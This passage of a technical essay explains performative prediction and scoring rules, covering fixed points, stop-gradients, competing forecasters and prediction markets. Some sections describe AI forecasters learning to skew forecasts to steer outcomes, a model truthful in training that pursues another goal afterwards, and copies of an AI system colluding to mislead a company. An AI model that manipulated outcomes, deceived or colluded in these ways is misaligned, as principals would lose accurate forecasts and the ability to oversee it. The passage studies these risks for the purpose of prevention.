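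These simulations are weak evidence. The paper reports 10,000 simulated datasets in one sentence and 400 in the next. The plots show medians, but unbiasedness is a property of the mean. In the clinic with two patients, the median charge for the truth is 0.04 although the mean is zero. Two or three observed outcomes are also too few to see both options twice, and the paper doesn't explain how the simulations handled this. None of this affects Lemma 1, which has its own proof. The simulations do illustrate how noisy the charges are. Even with 46 observed outcomes, the charge for the false forecast has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03, against a mean of 0.04.

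### Outcomes that depend on each other

Independence matters much more than the number of outcomes. Suppose that with probability ρ the second patient's outcome simply copies the first's, and otherwise the two are independent. The expected charge becomes

(q − x)² + ρq(1 − q),

so a fraction ρ of the reward for predictability returns. With ρ = 0.1, the clinic's forecaster reports 80.9%, as it did without the correction for ten patients. If every pair of patients is correlated in this way, observing more of them doesn't help. When ρ is 1, the charge is the ordinary Brier penalty and the best report is 90% again.

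A weak correlation between the two observations causes only limited error. With three possible outcomes and L = 0.2, if the second observation has a one-in-ten chance of copying the first, the charge keeps the error below about 0.020, compared with 0.163 under the quadratic rule.

Correlation can also come from the forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose it thinks the chance of recovery is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, depending on whether a new treatment works. The patients recover independently given either chance, but their outcomes are correlated from the forecaster's perspective, because one recovery makes the other more likely. A report of 80% now has an expected charge of 0.01, the variance of the unknown chance. With two outcomes, the expected charge therefore depends on the spread of the possible chances as well as their average, which was all that mattered with one outcome.

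This can be useful because it gives the forecaster a reason to research whether the treatment works. A forecaster that finds out can report 70% or 90% and avoid the penalty of 0.01. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect with a regulator who asks a drug company what share of patients a drug helps. Testing the drug on one patient lets the regulator elicit the company's average estimate. Testing it on two also lets her elicit the variance, which shows how unsure the company is.

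The spread causes misreporting only if the forecast can change it. For example, if an alarming forecast leads the clinic to drop the new treatment, the forecaster can avoid the penalty for the treatment's uncertainty by giving an alarming forecast. Observing ten thousand patients wouldn't solve this, because their outcomes all depend on whether the same treatment works. The principal would need separate cases in which the treatment's success was determined independently.

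### Where independent repeats exist

The method suits forecasts that apply to many similar cases, such as a clinic's recovery rate or the delivery time a shop shows its customers. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues mention replications of scientific experiments and engineering design as settings where independent observations are easy to get. A simulation of a performative forecast would also have to include the people who respond to the forecast.

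*Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) uses nearby data points in place of true repeats, so the cases needn't be identical. Suppose one patient has a 75% chance of recovery and the other 85%. If the forecast doesn't affect the difference between these chances, the charge is lowest for a report of 80%. If the forecast can affect the difference, the forecaster gains by widening it. The principal can prevent this by drawing both patients at random from a large group, so that each is equally likely to be of either type.

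An election happens once, and the next one has different candidates and a different forecast. The forecast is about a single winner, so the principal sees only one outcome even though millions of people vote. In a bank run, she can't count each depositor as an independent observation, because depositors withdraw when they see others doing so. She could use several banks as repeated observations if they received the same forecast and their depositors responded in the same way, but a panic at one bank can easily spread to the others.

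## What if the forecaster ignores its own influence?

So far, the forecaster has compared reports by what each would earn once people had reacted to it. Suppose instead that it takes the current outcome distribution as given and looks only for the report that scores best against that distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a standard for machine learning. They call a prediction *performatively stable* if no other prediction does better against the distribution that it has produced. For a scoring rule, this means

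S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every report p.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who treats the outcome distribution as fixed maximizes its expected score only by reporting that distribution. If the distribution is f(p*), the only best report is f(p*), so p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*).

This is Proposition 5 of Oesterheld and colleagues, and it holds for any number of outcomes and any amount of influence. Their impossibility theorem is about forecasters that maximise S(p, f(p)), so the two results don't conflict.

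Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and performatively optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, their coin matches the earlier event with an 80% chance. The stable forecast is 80% and the performatively optimal forecast is 90%.

A stable report can even be the worst one for the forecaster's score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* constructs prediction problems in which the only stable point has the highest expected loss. This needn't matter to a principal who wants accuracy, but any part of a system that still optimizes for the score may push the report away from the truth.

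### Moving at the same time or moving first

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the two standards as two versions of a game. One player chooses a report p and receives S(p, q). The other chooses a distribution q and receives S(q, f(p)), so its best choice is always f(p).

If the two players choose simultaneously, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither has a reason to change its choice, only when p = q and q = f(p), which makes p a fixed point. If the reporting player moves first, it knows that q will become f(p), so it chooses the report that maximises S(p, f(p)). This solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. For the 80% event, the reporting player reports 80% under simultaneous play and 90% if it moves first.

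The second player can stand for the forecaster's own model of the world, which updates whenever the forecaster considers a new report. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained only on historical data might reason this way, because its training never rewarded it for affecting outcomes. They also connect the game to causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action only by what it causes. A forecaster that followed this theory and believed its report didn't cause changes in f(p) could settle only on a fixed point.

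### Repeated best response

The simplest way to look for a stable report is to report p, find the resulting distribution f(p), report that next, and repeat. In the election between A, B and C, voters rally to A when B's printed chance exceeds C's. Starting from a very inaccurate report, the procedure finds the truth in two steps:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 20% | 70% | 10% |
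| Second report | 56.9% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Third report | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Voters react only to the printed gap between B and C, and their reaction never creates a gap between the real chances of B and C. The second report therefore has no gap for voters to react to, and the third is true. The response in the proof of Theorem 7 has the same feature. Under every strictly proper rule, that response makes a score-maximising forecaster misreport, but with it the procedure still reaches a true report in two steps.

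If the influence bound L is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. For the 80% event, reports starting at 100% go to 84%, then 80.8%, then 80.16%. Convergence can be slow when influence is strong. For the earlier response with L = 0.97, reports starting at 0% take 144 rounds to get within one percentage point of the truthful 80%.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining reaches a stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop when the updates become small. This test is sensible for probability forecasts, because the change from one report to the next equals the first report's inaccuracy. If a forecaster stops when the change is below one percentage point, the earlier of its last two reports is accurate to within a point.

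In machine learning generally, convergence also depends on the shape of the loss function. It doesn't depend on which strictly proper rule is used, because every such rule makes f(p) the best forecast when the outcome has distribution f(p). With conditional forecasts, one round is enough if the outcome's distribution given each response doesn't depend on the forecast. Similarly, Boeken and colleagues prove that when a model's parameters are estimated from conditional forecasts, retraining the model doesn't change the estimates, and the resulting forecasts are correct.

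If L is 1 or more, the procedure may never settle on one forecast. When the response rotates the triangle by a third of a turn, the reports cycle through three forecasts unless they start at the centre. In the Covid example, where no truthful forecast exists, the reports alternate between 0% and 100%.

Other algorithms may do better, but probably none is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once influence slightly exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm. This matters when there are a great many outcomes. With three outcomes, a forecaster that knew f could search the triangle.

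### Small steps towards the resulting distribution

The forecaster can also change its report gradually. In *repeated gradient ascent*, it moves its report slightly at each step in the direction that would most increase its score if the outcome distribution stayed fixed. Programmers implement this with a "stop-gradient", which treats f(p) as a constant when calculating the derivative. Treutlein and Hudson set out this approach in the forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which later became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

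The second section found two terms in the gradient of the expected payment, one for accuracy and one for influence:

Dg(p)(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p).

The stop-gradient removes the influence term from the gradient. The remaining term is zero at every fixed point, and it is zero only at fixed points if the scoring rule's curvature is positive in every direction.

For the quadratic rule, the remaining term is 2(f(p) − p), so each step moves the report part of the way towards the resulting distribution. Such steps converge from any starting point close enough to a fixed point p* if the influence at p* is below γ/β, where γ is the rule's smallest curvature at p* and β its largest (Oesterheld and colleagues, Proposition 9). This ratio is 1 for the quadratic rule. For the logarithmic rule, it is about 0.67 at the election's truthful report and only 0.03 at (0.495, 0.495, 0.01).

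This condition is stricter than necessary. If the influence at p* is below 1, small enough steps converge locally under any rule that is smooth and has positive curvature at p*. This is because every sufficiently small step reduces the distance from p*, when that distance is measured with less weight on the directions in which G curves most.

Small steps can also reach a truthful forecast where full steps fail. In the rotation example, moving the forecast halfway to the resulting distribution halves its distance to the centre each time. In the smoothed Covid example, where a forecast of 50% is truthful, full steps make the forecast alternate between 0% and 100%, but moving 1% of the way each time leads to 50%.

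Smaller steps don't help when a change in the forecast makes people respond in a way that moves the real probability in the same direction by a larger amount. At the bank's 60% fixed point, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the real chance of a run, so even the smallest steps move the forecast away from 60%.

### Learning from outcomes

After each outcome, a forecaster that doesn't know f can adjust its report in the direction that would have increased its score for that outcome. On average, this adjustment equals the stop-gradient step.

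With the quadratic rule and steadily shrinking steps of the right size, this amounts to reporting how often each outcome has occurred so far. Suppose the clinic from the previous section tells each new patient the share of earlier patients who recovered. If the forecast affects patients as before, this share approaches the truthful forecast of 80%, and after 1,000 patients it will typically be within about two percentage points of it.

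Old data slow this method down when influence is strong. With a straight-line response and L = 0.97, cutting the average distance to the fixed point tenfold would take about 10³³ times as many patients. Even so, the forecast would be fairly accurate for the patients who heard it, because the real chance would follow it closely.

The method also needs many similar cases in which people respond the same way. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same distribution. If patients learn to distrust the clinic's early forecasts, their response changes and the fixed point moves. A forecaster for a one-off election can't learn from repeated outcomes, so it would have to know how voters respond and work through the steps before publishing.

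### How training can bring the incentive back

A small change in the training method can restore the reward for influence. The table compares two gradients for the 80% event under the quadratic rule. A positive number means training raises the report.

| Report | Real chance | Average gradient at sampled outcomes | Gradient of the expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.24 |
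| 85% | 81% | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.32 | 0 |
| 100% | 84% | −0.64 | −0.24 |

The first gradient holds the outcome fixed and measures how a different report would have changed the score. The second also counts how a different report would have changed the chance of that outcome. Training settles at 80% with the first gradient and at 90% with the second.

Oesterheld and colleagues identify several common methods that follow the second gradient or otherwise favour the same reports:

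- *Policy gradients*, widely used in reinforcement learning, vary the report at random and make the higher-scoring reports more likely. If the system alternates between 79% and 81%, it earns 0.6775 on average for the lower report and 0.6823 for the higher one, so it learns to exaggerate.
- A system can estimate the average score for each possible report and then choose the highest. Its estimates include the effect of each report on the outcome, so it chooses 90%.
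- A developer might try several learning algorithms and keep the one with the highest total score. An algorithm that settles at 90% earns 0.692 per forecast, compared with 0.68 for one that settles at 80%. The developer would keep the first even if every algorithm used a stop-gradient internally.

The first of these is a practical concern for language models. The experiment described earlier, which used scoring rules as rewards, avoided it by asking only about events that had already resolved. If the same rewards were used for unresolved events, a model could earn more by choosing forecasts that made the outcomes easier to predict.

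Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that the right incentives in training don't guarantee the right behaviour afterwards. A model might give truthful forecasts throughout training but pursue some other goal when asked a new kind of question.

### Regret and accuracy

*Regret* measures how much better a forecaster could have scored with different reports. Oesterheld and colleagues compare each report P with f(P), the distribution that held after it, and score both against the outcome that actually happened. The regret after T forecasts is the sum of

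S(f(Pₜ), Yₜ) − S(Pₜ, Yₜ),

where Yₜ is the outcome after report Pₜ. The expected value of each term is the divergence between the report and the resulting distribution, which for the quadratic rule is the squared inaccuracy.

Their Theorem 10 shows that the average regret goes to zero exactly when the average inaccuracy does. It assumes the scores have bounded variance and that the response and the expected scores vary continuously over the reports the forecaster uses. The reports don't have to converge and could keep switching between several fixed points. If they do converge and the average regret goes to zero, the limit is a fixed point.

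This result depends heavily on what the forecaster's score is compared with when calculating regret. If the comparison were with someone who knew each outcome in advance, that person's score under the quadratic rule would always be 1, so minimising regret would mean maximising the score. The incentive to influence outcomes would then return. It would also return if each alternative report were scored on the outcome it would have caused.

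*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses a more common definition of regret, which compares the forecaster's score with that of the best single report for the whole sequence of outcomes. It proves that if average regret goes to zero, a random draw from the forecaster's past reports is approximately stable, however people respond. This means that, on average, no single report would have scored much better against the outcomes those reports produced.

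Like calibration, this kind of stability doesn't imply truthfulness. In the Covid example, a forecaster that reports the share of past cases in which a wave occurred alternates between exactly 50% and slightly higher figures. No single report would have done noticeably better, yet every forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points. The average regret, as Oesterheld and colleagues define it, stays near 0.5.

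Even Theorem 10 is only about average inaccuracy, which can go to zero while the forecaster still misreports on the 10th, 100th and 1,000th forecasts, and so on. This matters if the principal's most important decisions depend on those forecasts. The principal also can't calculate the regret without knowing f, so the theorem doesn't give her a new way to pay the forecaster.

### Forecasters who want the payment

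Performative stability changes how the forecaster chooses its report but not the payment rule, so a human expert paid by the quadratic rule still earns more by reporting 90% for the 80% event. The principal can ask the expert to ignore this incentive, but she can't tell from a report of 90% whether the expert has done so. The method therefore suits systems whose training she controls, though she must still check both how each version learns and how developers select between versions.

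If there are several truthful reports, the starting point usually determines which one the procedure reaches. For the bank, repeated best response gives:

| Round | Starting at 30% | Starting at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 83.5% |
| Limit | 10% | 90% |

Any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of forecaster safer than one that picks a fixed point to suit its own goal. But the bank's survival can depend on where the forecast happens to start, since the bank is likely to survive if it starts at 59% and likely to fail if it starts at 61%. If the forecaster learns from sampled outcomes, a few unlucky ones early on could also push its forecast across 60%.

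A newspaper that wants the bank to survive can start the procedure from a low figure, but it can't be sure how low to start without knowing f. If it tried several starting points and kept the highest-scoring forecaster, this selection would again favor some truthful reports over others. Under the exponential rule applied to the event of a run, the newspaper would keep a forecaster that had settled on 90%.

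## Does competition between forecasters help?

In the earlier choice between solar and wind energy, a single forecaster understated solar's chance of a profit so that the company would choose wind, whose outcome was easier to predict. Rubi Hudson's scheme in *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by adding a second forecaster. Each forecaster reports a probability distribution over the outcomes of every option. The company chooses an option, sees the outcome, and pays each forecaster its own score for that option minus the other's score.

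Let q be the true distribution for the chosen option, and p₁ and p₂ the two reports about it. The first forecaster's expected payment is

S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q) = [G(q) − D(p₁, q)] − [G(q) − D(p₂, q)] = D(p₂, q) − D(p₁, q).

The reward for a predictable outcome, G(q), appears in both forecasters' scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Each forecaster's payment then depends only on how much more accurate it is than its rival. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores, and G(q) still cancels.

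Suppose solar again has a 50% chance of a profit and wind 25%, the rival reports both truthfully, and the company uses the Brier score, so that D is the squared error. A forecaster that reports 20% for solar expects to lose 0.09 if the company still chooses solar. If the lie leads the company to choose wind instead, both forecasts for wind are true and the expected payment is zero. The forecaster would also have expected zero by reporting honestly, so it can't gain by lying.

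### What the main theorem guarantees

Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true distribution for every option, and that the forecasters are in a Nash equilibrium, so none can gain by changing only its own report. The company can rank distributions in any consistent way. It believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each option, then chooses the option that looks best.

Under these assumptions, the company takes the truly best option in every equilibrium, and all forecasters report that option's distribution truthfully. The theorem covers any finite number of outcomes.

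Believing the most favourable forecast sounds reckless, but the proof depends on it. A forecaster that tells the truth about every option never expects less than zero, because its own penalty is zero whatever the company chooses. The payments always add up to zero, so in equilibrium each forecaster must expect exactly zero. If the company were about to choose wind, however, some forecaster could earn more:

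- Suppose both forecasters report 60% for wind. Either can correct its own figure to 25%. The company still believes the other's 60% and chooses wind, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.1225.
- Suppose both report 20% for solar. Either can report 50% instead. The company believes it and chooses solar, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.09.

A company that wants to use both forecasts can average them if it maximises expected utility or has similar preferences. Averaging can fail in larger groups. If six forecasters all report 0% for solar and 25% for wind, one of them can raise solar's average to no more than 16.7% and lower wind's to no less than 20.8%. The company chooses wind whatever that forecaster does, so the false reports are an equilibrium. Hudson shows that the company can avoid this by picking one forecaster at random and following its forecasts. A December 2024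 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that averaging works in groups of any size if forecasters can change their reports together.

The company only has to say which distribution it prefers, without putting a number on its utility or sharing it with the forecasters. This suits the bank considering a loan, which cares about the chance of a loss as well as the average return. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that creates the right incentives for all such preferences, without favoring any option, outcome or forecaster, must have essentially this zero-sum form. A developer is therefore unlikely to create those incentives by accident.

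### Forecasts for the options not taken

Forecasters have no reason to lie about options that the company rejects, but they also have little reason to be accurate. But if a forecast is too far off, the rival can gain by getting the company to choose that option. Suppose wind's true chance of a profit is 45%. To get the company to choose wind over solar, the rival has to report just over 50% for wind, which lowers its expected score by about 0.05², or 0.0025. It gains if the other forecaster's error is more than five points, so only wind forecasts between 40% and 50% can be stable. If wind's true chance is 25%, any forecast from 0% to 50% can be stable. The logarithmic rule narrows this range by ruling out forecasts below about 8%.

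If the company always chose an option on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one, truthful reports about every option would in theory be the only equilibrium. In practice, even a tiny random error in a report would make the company choose an arbitrary option.

Choosing at random is more robust. Suppose the company takes the best-looking option 90% of the time and otherwise picks among the other options that have at least a 20% chance of a profit. Hudson proves that under rules like this one, equilibrium forecasts are truthful for every option that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method for a single forecaster, the company can exclude disastrous options and doesn't have to weight the scores.

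The company also doesn't have to ask about every option separately. It can split 1,024 options into two halves, ask what will happen if it chooses from each half, keep the better half, and repeat. The forecasters work out which option the company would eventually choose from each half, so ten comparisons lead to the best option.

### Why the forecasts should be conditional

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the Covid example, no single forecast can be true, and competition can't change that, but the conditional forecasts of 90% and 20% are both true.

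Even where a true unconditional forecast exists, competition can fail, because a forecaster may be able to make its rival's forecast false. Suppose the newspaper asks two forecasters for the chance of a run on the bank, prints the average, and pays each its Brier score minus the other's. Suppose also that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if printed. If both forecasters report 60%, each expects zero. If one switches to 90%, the newspaper prints 75% and the real chance becomes 77.2%. The rival is then wrong by 17.2 points and the switcher by 12.8, so the switcher expects to gain 0.013.

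If both forecasters report a 90% chance of a run, one of them can switch to 0%. The newspaper then prints 45%, the real chance falls to 41.5%, and the switcher expects to gain 0.064. But if both report 10%, neither can gain by switching, because one forecaster can't raise the average above 55%, and the chance of a run doesn't exceed the printed figure until that figure passes 60%. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the bank probably survives. This is luck, because if the middle fixed point were 40% instead of 60%, the only equilibrium would be for both to report 90%.

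When influence is weak, a forecaster can't gain this way. Suppose the rival reports the fixed point p*, and the forecaster reports p* + d, where d is a vector. The printed average moves by d/2, so the real distribution moves by some vector e no longer than L‖d‖/2. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected payment is

‖e‖² − ‖d − e‖² = 2d·e − ‖d‖² ≤ −(1 − L)‖d‖².

If L is below 1, a forecaster therefore loses by misreporting, and the only equilibrium is for both forecasters to report truthfully. The argument holds for any number of outcomes. In the election between A, B and C, where L was 0.2, a lone forecaster misreported under the quadratic rule, but two competing forecasters would both report the truth. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover payments that depend on a rival's report.

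The newspaper can drop the condition on L by printing only the first forecaster's report p and showing it to the second forecaster, who then reports in secret. The second can't influence the outcome, so it reports f(p). The first forecaster's expected payoff is then −D(p, f(p)), the penalty for inaccuracy alone, which the principal previously had to estimate from repeated outcomes. Under any strictly proper rule with finite scores, and for any number of outcomes, its best reports are exactly the fixed points, if there are any. But it is again indifferent between telling depositors 10% and telling them 90%. With conditional forecasts, the principal chooses between such options herself.

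### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the scheme on an artificial problem with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network generated the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose probabilistically and was more likely to choose options with higher expected utility. The forecasting models were trained on the logarithmic score, and the training gradient included each forecast's effect on the decision, so training directly rewarded influence.

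The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of the competition. In one, the model competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, the model made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of its network (dropout), and the two forecasts competed against each other.

Without competition, the model became the most accurate about whichever option the decision maker chose. Its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. The worse a forecast for an option was, the more the model gained by steering the decision away from that option, and the less it gained by correcting the forecast. Under both versions of the competition, accuracy across all options and the decision maker's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant,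 though the paper shows their size only in plots.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to influence decisions. Competition against an identical copy removed this behaviour about as well as training that ignored the forecast's influence. This is expected because the model and its copy always get equal scores, so the model gains nothing by steering the decision towards another option, and only the incentive for accuracy remains in the gradient. Competing against a copy is in effect the stop-gradient from the previous section.

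Competition between two different forecasts removed the behaviour faster and more fully than ignoring influence did. This difference was significant, but the advantage over the identical copy was not. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* speculates that the decision maker tried a wider range of options, while the published version suggests that the more accurate forecast gained from having its option chosen.

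These experiments are encouraging but don't test the main theorem closely. The decision maker had some chance of choosing any option, but the theorem is about one who always chooses the option that looks best. The results changed little in a further check where only options with above-average prospects could be chosen. Both competing forecasts also came from the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about competition between forecasters who know different things.

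### Prediction markets

Competition can also reduce misreporting without zero-sum payments, by leaving each forecaster with little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which each trader n submits a forecast pₙ and has a weight wₙ, its share of the market's capital. The market forecast p̂ is the weighted average, and the outcome follows f(p̂). Each trader receives an ordinary proper score for its own forecast. In a Nash equilibrium in which no trader randomises, and given the same smoothness as in Theorem 3,

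‖f(p̂) − pₙ‖ ≤ wₙL‖g(pₙ)‖/γ.

This is the error limit from Theorem 3 multiplied by the trader's weight. A trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the influence, so it gains little by misreporting. If all traders are small, all their forecasts are close to f(p̂), and so is their average, which makes the market forecast nearly a fixed point. For the event with an 80% chance, equal traders under the quadratic rule would report the following:

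| Traders | Market forecast | Real chance | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 80.9% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 80.8% | 80.2% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 0.06 |

The result holds for any number of outcomes. With three outcomes, L = 0.2 and 100 equal traders, the quadratic rule keeps the error below about 0.0016. By Theorem 7, no strictly proper rule can guarantee an error below 0.0024 from a single forecaster. The guarantee for small traders requires a finite limit on the ratio of stake to curvature, which the logarithmic rule lacks when there are three outcomes.

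One large trader can make the market forecast inaccurate. If it holds half the capital and the other traders are all very small, the market forecast for the same event is 82.1%, while the real chance is 80.4%. The small traders all report 80.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that readers might then follow the small traders instead, but that would violate the model's assumption that the outcome depends on the market average.

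The model assumes that each trader reports once and knows f. Oesterheld and colleagues don't establish when an equilibrium exists or what happens when traders forecast repeatedly. Small traders also can't protect the bank from a self-fulfilling panic. If the market forecast is 90%, a run is 90% likely, and no single trader can move the forecast far enough to change that.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) has a similar result about firms that use predictions to serve customers. It defines a firm's performative power as how much the firm can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions or other actions. A firm with little power can't do better than fit its model to the data it observes, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a firm's gain from steering people is at most proportional to its power. The theory covers prediction losses in general, so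 it isn't limited to two outcomes, but it doesn't by itself establish whether a forecast is true.

In *Performative Power*, two firms can be enough to reduce each other's power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this with Bertrand's model of price competition, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profits. In the prediction market, two traders still left an error of 3.4 points. A customer can leave a firm that tries to steer her, but both traders' forecasts affect the same event.

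### Collusion, unequal knowledge and outside interests

Under zero-sum payments, two forecasters can't earn money to share by colluding, but they don't lose any either. If both report 20% for solar and 25% for wind, the company chooses wind, and both expect a payment of zero, as they would if both reported honestly. Either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, which should deter strangers from making one. It may not deter two copies of an AI system that want the company to choose wind for reasons other than payment. If a copy expects the other to match its report, it expects a payment of zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be truthful.

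Traders in the prediction market can gain by colluding. If all 100 report 90% for the 80% event, each expects a score of 0.692 instead of 0.680. Together they have the influence of a single forecaster, so they regain the original incentive to exaggerate.

Unequal knowledge is a more basic problem for *Joint Scoring Rules*, because the theorem relies on each forecaster to correct the others. Suppose solar has a 50% chance of a profit and wind has a 40% chance, but the rival mistakenly gives wind only 10%. A better-informed forecaster can report 51% for wind so that the company chooses it. This report is wrong by 11 points and the rival's by 30, so the better-informed forecaster expects to gain about 0.078 by leading the company to the worse option. An honest mistake can also mislead the company directly. If the rival overrates wind at 60%, the company believes it, and the better-informed forecaster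 gains from the error but can't prevent it.

Hudson leaves unequal information between forecasters as an open problem. Using two copies of one model makes the forecasters' knowledge more similar but also makes collusion easier. A principal who can measure her utility could instead give the forecasters separate tasks. One recommends an option and receives a small share of the resulting utility. The other then forecasts that option's outcome and receives an ordinary proper score. The second forecaster can't affect the choice, so it has no reason to misreport, even if the two know different things. This also works for any number of outcomes, but the quality of the recommendation is limited by the first forecaster's knowledge.

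A forecaster may also have an outside interest in the decision, such as shares in a wind company. To make wind look better than solar when its rival is truthful, the forecaster has to overstate wind's chance by at least the gap between the two options. This costs it 0.0625 when the gap is 25 points, but only 0.0025 when the gap is five points. Small outside interests can therefore lead the company making the decision to choose a slightly worse option, but not a much worse one. That company can raise the cost of overstating by scaling up the payments.

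In the prediction market, an outside interest in the event increases a trader's stake but not its influence. Suppose each of the 100 traders in the 80% example also owns an asset that gives it ten times the stake in the event that the market does. The error rises from 0.06 to about 0.66 points, still far below the eight points for a single forecaster with no outside interest. But if a depositor's savings were thousands of times larger than any likely winnings, the depositor would need a far smaller share of the market for its forecast to be trustworthy.
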